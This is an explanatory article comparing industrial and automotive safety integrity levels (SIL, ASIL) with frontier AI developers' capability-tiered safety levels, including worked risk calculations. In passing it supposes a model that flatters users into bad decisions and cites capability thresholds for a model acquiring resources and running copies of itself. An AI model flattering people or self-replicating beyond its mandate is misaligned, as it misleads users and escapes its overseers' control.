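# Safety integrity levels and capability-tiered safety levels for frontier AI models

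## What are the two kinds of safety level, and what does each one grade?

A safety level sets out how much an organisation has to do to protect people before it may run a plant, sell a car or release software, and higher levels require more. Engineers have used safety levels for decades. Factories and chemical works use the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, and carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Developers of artificial intelligence began to publish their own safety levels in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar schemes.

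The two kinds of safety level grade different things. SIL and ASIL are integrity levels, which specify how dependable one protective function must be, given a danger that engineers have already identified. AI Safety Levels and similar schemes are capability tiers, which set the protections a developer must put around a model according to what the model can do.

### The basic terms

A car's electric rear window, with a child in the back seat, illustrates the basic engineering terms. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the closing window. *Risk* is the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, which here depends on how often children leave their fingers in the gap and whether the motor can do worse than pinch them. A *safety function* is a specified action that keeps equipment safe or brings it to a safe state, such as the control unit stopping the glass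 when it detects resistance. The definitions of hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, as given in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how to argue for the safety of advanced AI. The window example comes from *Functional safety* (2015), a brochure for general readers by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the standards body behind the SIL scale.

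The IEC states that zero risk does not exist and that the aim is to reduce risk to a tolerable level. According to the guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), designers should first try to remove or reduce the hazard itself, for instance by using a weaker window motor. Safety functions are one way of dealing with what remains.

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that is not built for any single task and is used in many products and settings. The same model may help a student revise for an exam and answer a bank's customers. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses nearly this definition. The newest model behind a leading chatbot qualifies today, but after a few more rounds of releases it will no longer be a frontier model, even though it will still be general-purpose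 and may not have changed at all.

### An overfill shut-off on a chemical tank

If the pumps filling a storage tank at a chemical works don't stop in time, the tank overflows, and if the liquid is flammable, its vapour may ignite. The operator therefore fits an overfill shut-off. OGN's *An automated overfill prevention system is isolated from other systems*, a trade article, describes two designs. A manual system raises an alarm in the control room and out in the field, and staff then have to close the valve or switch off the pump. An automatic system does this without staff.

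The automatic shut-off must close the valve when the liquid passes a certain mark. A SIL grades a separate requirement, which is how sure the operator needs to be that the valve will close. This is hard to establish because the sensor, the control logic and the valve must all work, and the function can fail in many ways. The IEC's list includes hardware faults, software faults, human error, heat, electrical interference, loss of power, and mistakes in the specification, such as leaving out a safety function that one mode of operation needed.

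The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 shows why the second requirement matters. The depot had an overfill switch to monitor the fuel level, and the people who installed it had correctly seen what it needed to guard against, but it failed while workers were pumping fuel into a tank. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) describes how the fuel spilled into the bund (the walled area around the tank), vaporised, reached an ignition source and exploded. Twenty tanks collapsed and the fire burned for four days. Nobody died, but the blast damaged homes and residents had to leave.

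The grade also depends on where the function sits. The IEC ties its four SILs to the risks of the application, with SIL 4 for protection against the highest. The same switch on a tank of rainwater would need very little integrity, because very little follows if it fails. (How engineers get from a hazard to a particular SIL is a calculation with several steps.)

### A model that can help a novice make a weapon

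A model might know enough biology to give real help to someone who has at most an undergraduate science degree and wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a capability threshold for almost exactly this ability, and it covers chemical weapons as well. A *capability threshold* is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

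The model has no equivalent of the tank's valve until the developer adds one. Crossing the threshold requires a set of measures around the whole model, which Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections: filters that screen for dangerous content, controls on who may bypass those filters, paid and unpaid attempts to break them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In its stated plan, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for this purpose, but it sets no failure rate of the kind an engineer might demand of a shut-off. The tier applies because of the model's ability, without any estimate of how many people are likely to attempt such a weapon.

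McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported in September that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This is decent evidence that some people are attempting the kind of misuse the safeguards are meant to stop, but much weaker evidence about how much the model would have helped them.

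Developers generally find it hard to tell how dangerous a model is, whereas engineers at a fuel depot know that an overflowing tank of petrol is dangerous and are unsure only about the equipment. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. It had already switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. A developer can therefore apply a capability tier without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold, but an engineer needs to identify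 the hazard before assigning a SIL.

### Failure, ability and context

The cases also differ in where the harm comes from. A stuck valve has failed, but a model that gives a novice correct instructions for growing a pathogen may be working correctly, and the harm comes from what it is able to do. Safety engineers use the term "safety of the intended function" for the question of whether a system is safe even when it operates as designed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, think this is the closest match in traditional engineering to what frontier developers are doing. They add that the car industry, where work on the question is now most explicit, had perhaps overlooked it before.

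McDermid and colleagues at the University of York attribute the deeper disagreement to context. In traditional safety engineering, which they call "downstream", engineers assess a system in the setting where people use it. Their example is a humanoid robot, whose risks depend on where it works. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and worry about the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they come near. Frontier AI safety, which they call "upstream", treats risk as an aspect of capability and mostly assesses it without reference to any particular use.

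Grading a model's capabilities upstream is understandable, because a developer who releases a general-purpose model cannot list every place it will be used, and the model carries the ability to help with a weapon into all of them. From the downstream side, though, this grading looks incomplete. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, for example, include a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues point out that such a model might do great harm, search for signs of cancer, or produce a very large number of cat pictures. In their terms, the ability is not yet a hazard, and nobody can weigh its risk or benefit outside an application.

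The scales also differ in how severe a harm must be to fall within their scope. Functional safety, the branch of engineering to which SILs belong, covers harm to even one person, such as a shopper caught in a door. Anthropic restricts its scaling policy to catastrophic risks, which it defines as the most severe potential harms, and leaves other risks to its usage rules and separate research. A model that flatters its users into bad decisions may slightly harm many people without coming near a catastrophic-risk threshold.

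### How the two scales arose

The engineering scales are a generation older, and committees wrote them. The AI scales began as one company's policy.

- **1998.** The IEC publishes the first part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), which everyone knows by its number, IEC 61508. It is a general standard, and several industries have since derived their own from it. IEC (2010) is the second edition.
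- **2011.** The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 26262, which sets out ASILs for road vehicles. A second edition follows in 2018.
- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed itself to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.
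- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, sign the Seoul commitments. Each promises to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. The signatories may define the thresholds by capability, but also by estimated risk or by the context of deployment. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British government's page for the pledge, records that more organisations joined later.
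- **February 2026.** Anthropic rewrites its policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, on the ground that one company acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low.

The rewrite also changed what ASLs are used for. The term first referred both to classes of model and to the safeguards they needed, but from October 2024 it referred only to sets of safeguards. Anthropic still uses it for the protections around its existing models. For more capable future models, Anthropic has dropped fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

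IEC 61508 has gone through two editions since 1998, while Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. This is partly because AI technology changes quickly, and partly because a company can amend its own policy with its board's approval, whereas manufacturers, suppliers and certifiers all rely on the IEC's text and would have to follow any change.

### The analogy in the literature

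Feakins and colleagues, also at York, compared the two kinds of level in a March 2026 paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They list SILs among the methods a safety case can draw on, and call AI Safety Levels and critical capability levels a "potential analogue" already present in frontier AI. They note that industry standards usually underpin SILs, while the AI levels rest on voluntary commitments. They suggest writing industry standards for the particular hazards that make up the AI levels, similar to ISO 26262, which carmakers can follow.

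They recommend this "despite long-standing reservations about SILs" in their own field, and cite a 2001 paper that raises such reservations. The paper, on the evidence for software safety, is by John McDermid, who later wrote about upstream and downstream safety.

The proposal is modest, and the comparison takes up one paragraph. Feakins and colleagues do not say which ASL would match which SIL. Matching them seems hard, because a SIL applies to a single device, such as a shut-off valve, while an ASL applies to all the safeguards around a model. A SIL might be closer to a grade for one safeguard, such as the filter that blocks questions about weapons, because that filter has a specified job and one can at least ask how often it fails.

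AI developers justify their use of safety cases by pointing to the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if developers also adopt the methods that made safety cases work there, starting with identifying hazards and continuing through the whole life of the system. This condition seems just as fair for safety levels.

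## How does IEC 61508 turn a hazard into a safety integrity level?

Engineers determine a SIL by comparing two rates: how often the harm would happen without the safety function, and the highest rate allowed. The safety function has to reduce the first rate to the second, and a larger reduction requires a higher SIL. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the work goes into finding the two rates.

### Setting the boundary and finding the hazards

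Engineers begin by deciding which equipment the analysis covers. The IEC calls this the "equipment under control", and it may be a whole plant, one machine, a car or a stretch of railway track. Mary Ann Lundteigen, an engineering professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the method in a 2026 lecture chapter, *Functional safety*, which has the same title as the IEC's brochure. She excludes the equipment's own safety systems, because engineers add those only after they know the danger. The ordinary control system counts towards the risk, because a fault there often starts the trouble. She also warns against drawing the boundary too tightly. For example, a ship's propeller is a poor choice on its own, because its interaction with the engine affects the risk. For the storage tank, a sensible boundary would include the pipes that fill and empty it.

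Next, the engineers look for hazards. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which people who design, run and maintain the equipment go through the plant section by section. They combine a property, such as flow, pressure or level, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For the tank, "more level" leads to the overflow. The group then records the overflow's possible causes and consequences, the existing protections, and how frequent and severe the event would be. Most of the method concerns things that break, but in the second edition of the standard, the IEC also requires the analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. It leaves the security measures to other standards.

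### Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Someone then has to set a limit on how often the harm may happen. The IEC does not supply this number, so it comes from authorities, companies or society at large, depending on the industry. Lundteigen notes that setting it is hard because any limit implies that some deaths are acceptable, however rare. She gives the example of offshore oil and gas, where companies often tolerate losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, at most once in 10,000 years. The limit for any single event that could cause such a loss is often ten times stricter.

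Many industries use a range of risk instead of a single limit. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a very high risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, and a very low one needs no further reduction. In between, the operator must keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. "Grossly" has no precise definition, but Lundteigen's rule of thumb is that operators should spend more when the risk is close to unacceptable.

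### The tank example

Suppose the tank would overfill once every ten years if it had no shut-off, a demand rate of 0.1 a year. Suppose also that every overflow would cause the harm, and that the operator will tolerate this harm at a rate of 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. The largest acceptable probability that the shut-off fails when the tank needs it is the tolerable rate divided by the demand rate:

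0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The shut-off may therefore fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. Engineers often invert this fraction and call the result the risk reduction factor, which here is 2,000. The factor depends only on the ratio of the demand rate to the tolerable rate, so it is also 2,000 in Lundteigen's example, where pressure in a tank rises too high once every five years and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years.

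The engineers then look up the result in the standard's tables of target failure measures, shown here side by side. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | One failure in | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
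| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A failure probability of 0.0005 lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the shut-off needs SIL 3. The operator has to keep the exact figure as well as the level, because a shut-off that failed on 9 in 10,000 demands would still be within SIL 3, but the tank would overflow at almost twice the tolerable rate.

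The probability on demand applies to functions in "low demand" mode, which have to act less than once a year on average. The tank's shut-off, with one demand in ten years, is one of these. The hourly rate applies when demands come more often than that, or when the function works continuously as part of normal operation, as many railway signalling functions do. A probability per demand would be misleading there, because a function that fails only once in 1,000 demands will still fail about nine times a year if it has to act every hour. The two columns roughly agree at the border between the modes, where one demand a year with a failure probability of 0.1 means 0.1 failures a year, or about 10⁻⁵ an hour.

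The required SIL depends on estimates such as the chance of ignition, even when the equipment and the danger stay the same. If only one overflow in ten would ignite and hurt someone, the shut-off could fail on 5 in 1,000 demands and SIL 2 would be enough.

### Sharing the work between several protections

Engineers can allocate part of the factor of 2,000 to other protections, so the shut-off has to supply only what remains. In Lundteigen's calculation, if a separate protection fails at most 5 times in 100, the safety function needs a failure probability of at most 1 in 100, because 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A probability of 1 in 100 is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and she chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. A purely mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, gets no SIL because the standard covers only electrical, electronic and programmable systems.

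Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. If the alarm and the automatic shut-off read the same level sensor, one stuck sensor disables both, and the real risk is far higher than the calculated risk.

A real hazard also has several causes, which engineers often handle with a table called a layers of protection analysis. They give each cause its own row, multiply its yearly frequency by the failure probability of every protection that would work against it, and add up the results. In Lundteigen's example, a tank with its existing protections would still suffer a dangerous overpressure once in 833 years, against a limit of once in 10,000. Adding a safety function with a failure probability of 0.05 reduces this to about once in 16,700 years, so the new function needs only SIL 1. The method lets engineers credit ordinary process control with reducing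 the frequency by a factor of ten at most, because a larger credit would assume that a system outside the standard is more dependable than a SIL 1 function has to be.

### The risk graph

Where nobody has good frequencies, engineers can use a risk graph, a kind of decision tree with words in place of most of the numbers. Part 5 of the standard contains an example, along with other methods that users may replace with their own. The team answers four questions:

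- How bad would the consequence be, from a minor injury to very many deaths?
- Are people in the danger zone rarely, or often?
- Could they get out of the way, or would that be almost impossible?
- How likely is the unwanted event if the safety function is not there?

Each answer selects a branch, and the path ends in one of the four SILs, a finding that the case needs no special safety requirement, or a finding that a single electronic safety system is not enough. In the usual form of the graph, a step down in the likelihood of the event lowers the result by one level. For the tank, the team might answer that several people could die, that staff are seldom near it, that they could hardly escape a burning vapour cloud, and that overfilling is fairly unlikely.

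The graph is quick to use and doesn't require anyone to defend a figure such as 0.1 a year. It still depends on a tolerable risk, because somebody has to calibrate the branches so that the SIL at the end of each path reduces the risk to that level. A team that uses another company's graph also adopts its view of what is tolerable, perhaps without noticing. The method seems unlikely to change soon, because Genorma's catalogue page *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts as changes in the forthcoming third edition of Part 5.

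### What a SIL belongs to

Each of these methods assigns a SIL to one safety function, not to the plant or the company that runs it. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and speed control are SIL 4, while vehicle door management is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in railways. IEC 61508 doesn't set a SIL for any particular function. Industry committees may set one, or engineers derive it case by case.

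A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which can be confusing because manufacturers sell products with "SIL certificates". A certificate for a controller is evidence that engineers can use it in a safety function up to a certain SIL. The function also needs a sensor and a valve, and its failure probability is roughly the sum of the probabilities for all three parts. Three parts that each just qualify for SIL 3 can therefore make a function that only reaches SIL 2. In its 2025 draft of a new Part 1, the IEC included a note that users can apply the standard to a component or a tool, but that this does not give part of a safety function a final SIL.

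### Failures engineers can calculate and failures they can't

Besides labelling a numerical target, the SIL determines how people must design, build and check the function, because that target covers only some of the ways the function can fail.

Random hardware failures come from processes such as wear and corrosion. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from many valves give a usable rate. For a single device that staff test at regular intervals, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

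failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

where the rate counts only dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test. Suppose a valve has one such failure per million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests bring it down to about 0.00037. That would leave the tank's sensor and control logic with about 0.00013 between them out of the 0.0005 for the whole function. More frequent tests don't make the valve any better, as Lundteigen notes. They shorten the time for which it can be broken without anyone knowing.

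Even when the calculated failure figure is good, IEC 61508 may require redundant hardware, such as a second sensor, so that one fault cannot disable the function. This depends on the level and on how complex the devices are. Engineers must also keep recording failures during operation and recalculate the figure, since the equipment may fail more often in use than calculated.

Systematic failures come from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a design flaw or a bad maintenance procedure. All software faults are systematic, because software doesn't wear out. A faulty program fails in the same way whenever the triggering conditions return. Adding a second controller that runs the same program doesn't help, because it has the same fault. If the tank's software misreads the level on every overfill, the shut-off will fail on every demand, and the calculation from valve and sensor data won't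 reveal the problem.

The IEC accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures, so it prescribes ways of avoiding and controlling them instead. Under the standard, a developer who meets all the requirements for a level may claim that the function has achieved its target failure measure. The hardware failure rate is estimated from data, but the software figure is closer to an agreed credit for careful work, based on industrial experience and judgement. This is one reason why some engineers doubt SILs.

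IEC 61508 prescribes stricter techniques at higher SILs. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, each technique has a grade for each SIL: mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, or not recommended. Project management is mandatory at every SIL, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Formal mathematical methods for hardware design have no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and are one of several recommended options from SIL 2 upward. For software, systematically checking the error-prone parts of a programming language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

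The required SIL can limit how engineers program a controller. In the safety manual for one of its industrial controllers, the manufacturer ABB allows sequential function charts, a graphical way of programming step-by-step processes, only up to SIL 2. It allows a text-based language up to SIL 3, but without loops.

### What Part 3 says about artificial intelligence

In the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays, many safety engineers objected that software was opaque and hard to verify, and that its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of efforts to answer these objections. Much the same objections now apply to AI, which the current edition, from 2010, barely covers.

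The main passage is one row of a table in Part 3, which covers software. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes it as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The grade at SIL 1 is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in the workplace. The entry therefore concerns AI used for fault correction, meaning software that responds to faults in the control system itself. The explanation in Part 7 fits this narrow reading, since it describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults and supports maintenance. It is surprisingly positive about how efficiently AI can do this.

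"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains the grade as strong advice against a technique, and developers who use the technique anyway should justify their choice.

Other readers interpret the row more broadly. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on critical infrastructure, treats it as advice against AI of any kind at SIL 2 and above, and Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The wording of the row doesn't support either claim. A better argument against using AI comes from a companion table of desirable properties of software architecture, including correctness against a specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. Lundteigen explains why a trained system struggles with each. For instance, its specification is only implicit in the training data, and nobody can review its code line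 by line. These difficulties arise whether the AI is correcting faults or closing the valve.

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row does not apply when AI carries out the safety function itself, because the AI is then a feature of the system rather than a reaction to a fault. The method for finding the SIL treats the control system as a black box, so engineers can set the level from the consequences of failure, as they would for any other technology. A nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override would normally need none.

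It is hard to show that the AI meets its level. Braband and Schäbe propose treating its errors as random and giving them a share of the failure budget alongside the valve and the sensor. For that, the developer needs a trustworthy error rate, which requires training data that represent the real conditions and a model the assessor can inspect. Evidence from use alone would, by their figures, require 3 million hours without failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their worked example, a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, is far simpler than a large language model.

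*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* puts typical accuracy targets for AI models at 80 to 99%. If every error were a dangerous failure on demand, a system at 99% would fail once in 100 demands. That would just reach the best end of SIL 1, but it is 20 times as often as the tank's shut-off is allowed to fail.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. The final vote on Part 3 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

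The new edition handles AI mostly by referring to other documents. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 lists as a change that all requirements on the use of AI "are limited to the references in Scope to external guidance". Taken literally, that would remove the row on fault correction, or at least its force. But the draft keeps the table that contained the row, and the later list of changes in Genorma's catalogue has no entry on AI for Part 3, so it is uncertain whether the IEC will keep the row in the final text.

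The change is clearer in Part 1. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* records that the scope now deals with AI by "software technology class". The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but suitable additional methods exist. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. Under the IEC's 2025 draft, the standard applies alone to class I and together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. The draft scope does not provide for class III software, which would probably include large language models today, although engineers could still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

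## How does ISO 26262 combine severity, exposure and controllability?

To find an ASIL, a carmaker's engineers suppose that a function has gone wrong in a particular driving situation. They rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily people could avoid the harm, then look up the three ratings in a table. Unlike the operator of the storage tank, they don't have to choose a tolerable rate of harm, because the table is already based on a judgement about what is tolerable. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on automated driving, describes the risk assessment in ISO 26262 as implicit for much the same reason.

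### From a function to a hazardous event

Engineers first define the "item", the system or group of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle, before they consider circuits and software. In the master's thesis *Development and analysis of car rearlights in accordance with the standard ISO26262*, D'Onofrio divides the item into brake lights, tail lights and turn lights, and states when each must come on.

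Next, they list the ways the function could go wrong, often using HAZOP guide words. A study of automated lane centring for the American road safety agency, NHTSA, used seven guide words, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". The analysts applied them to 24 functions and found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could endanger someone. Using these results and a second method, they identified five hazards for the whole vehicle, such as the system steering the car out of its lane.

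The engineers can't rate a hazard without specifying a driving situation, since a car that drifts sideways at walking pace is much less dangerous than one that drifts at 130 km/h. They therefore pair each hazard with driving situations and call each pair a hazardous event. The lane-centring analysis used 48 situations, based on speed, type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present. The hazard takes the highest ASIL among its events.

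Engineers rate the item without counting its internal safety mechanisms (*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, 2020). If they counted these mechanisms, a good backup would lower the ASIL, and the lower ASIL would then justify a worse backup.

### The three ratings

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
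| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: at least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: at least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1 to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: under 90% avoid harm |
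| 4 | – | High: over 10% of operating time | – |

The percentages are guidance from an annex to the standard. For severity, the annex uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (the worst). An event is S1 if the chance of any injury is above 10%, S2 if the chance of an injury graded 3 or higher is above 10%, and S3 if the chance of an injury graded 5 or 6 is above 10%. An S3 event could therefore well kill someone, though most people might survive it. Damage to property doesn't count towards severity.

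Exposure rates how common a driving situation is, not how likely a fault is. Motorway driving can have high exposure even if the car's brakes never fail. Engineers can rate exposure by duration, as in the table, or by how often a situation occurs, which suits short events such as pulling away from a bus stop. Either way, the rating describes the use of one vehicle, so it doesn't depend on how many the company sells. The German carmakers' association publishes a catalogue of typical exposure ratings so that each company doesn't have to work them out again. Cruder rules don't seem to work well. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models carry out this analysis, includes a simple program that starts from E4 for urban roads and motorways and E3 for parking. The program rated exposure less well than all 18 model configurations in the comparison.

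A higher controllability class means less control, with C3 the least controllable. The class usually reflects how well an average driver could control the situation, but the consultancy Kugler Maag points out that pedestrians also count if they could jump clear. In a study of driver assistance on buses, the US Federal Transit Administration rated trained bus drivers as better able to handle failures than ordinary motorists, which lowered some of the ASILs. Engineers may also count outside help, such as a separate braking system, provided that the fault being assessed can't disable it too.

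### From ratings to an ASIL

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

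QM stands for "quality management" and means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Half of the 36 combinations are rated QM, and only one is rated ASIL D.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes a shortcut that adds the severity, exposure and controllability ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL.

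Adding the ratings has some justification because the exposure classes with percentages are roughly a factor of ten apart, so moving down one class and losing one ASIL is roughly like dividing the risk by ten. The same step in severity or controllability is harder to justify as a factor of ten, but the table gives it equal weight. Because the ratings are added, a potentially fatal event can be rated ASIL A or QM. NHTSA's analysts stress that the lower rating means the injury is rarer or easier to avoid, not less severe.

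Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls SILs one-dimensional, because they involve only a probability of failure, and ASILs three-dimensional. This is true of the standards' definitions of the levels, but their methods differ less, because the risk graph in IEC 61508 also covers the consequence, whether people are present and their chance of escape.

### Unintended braking and lost tail lights

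Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason at 120 km/h on a motorway. A car behind may run into it at high speed, and people could die, so the severity is S3. A typical car easily spends more than 10% of its operating time driving at this sort of speed on a motorway, so the exposure is E4. The driver can't release brakes that the car itself is applying, and whoever is behind has very little time to react, so the controllability is C3. The sum is 10, so preventing this event needs ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking among its examples of ASIL D. If gentler braking could cause only S2 injuries and nearly every following driver could cope (C1), the sum would be 7 and the level ASIL A.

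The result also depends on how narrowly the engineers describe the situation. If they wrote "on a wet motorway at night with a lorry close behind", they might rate the exposure E2 and arrive at ASIL B, though the brakes would be no safer. The Federal Transit Administration notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to define situations broadly enough to prevent this.

Suppose both tail lights go out at night on an unlit country road. A driver coming up from behind could hit the car at speed, so the severity is again S3. Cars spend perhaps 1 to 10% of their driving time on unlit roads at night, so the exposure is E3. The driver behind has headlights, and the car still has its reflectors and brake lights, so almost everyone should manage to slow down, which makes the controllability C1. The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* also gives ASIL A for losing the rear lights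 on both sides.

A more cautious team might choose C2, which would raise the level to B. D'Onofrio uses ASIL B for all three kinds of rear light and takes the safety goals from documents on cars already on the market. Both levels seem defensible. They are hard to compare with the industry's own because most carmakers don't publish their ASILs, for competitive and liability reasons.

If only one tail light fails, the other still marks the car, so a team could reasonably choose C0 and assign no ASIL. *Safety Use Case Example* (2025), from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardises car software, treats headlights similarly. It rates the loss of both dipped headlights as ASIL B but doesn't consider the loss of one directly hazardous. Engineers still have to deal with the first failure, because a second would leave the road dark.

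### What an ASIL requires

ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL to each safety goal, such as "prevent unintended hard braking", and every requirement derived from that goal inherits that ASIL. A part that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

For hardware, the standard sets targets for random failures that would violate the safety goal. According to Schildbach, the limit is 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Ten per billion hours is one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous driving, and is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the IEC's table. Engineers must also calculate how well the design handles single faults and faults that stay hidden until another one occurs.

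For software, the ASIL determines the development methods, much as a SIL does, with similar grades of recommendation. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) lists ways of handling errors. Of these, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced service, at ASIL C. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. Higher levels also call for more independent reviews of the work.

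A company can avoid much of this work for a part with a long record in use and very few incidents. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives a limit of one incident per billion hours, ten times stricter than the hardware target for a new design. The limit is ten times looser at each lower level, reaching 1,000 incidents per billion hours at ASIL A.

### Splitting a requirement between independent elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows decomposition. Engineers give one requirement to two elements that can each satisfy it alone, and develop them to lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts add up to the original.

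In the braking example, one controller could decide when to brake, while a second, with its own sensors, checks the decision and blocks any braking that has no cause. Each could then be ASIL B, since both would have to fail before the car braked for no reason. The tank operator also divided the work between protections, but by multiplying failure probabilities, whereas carmakers split the level itself.

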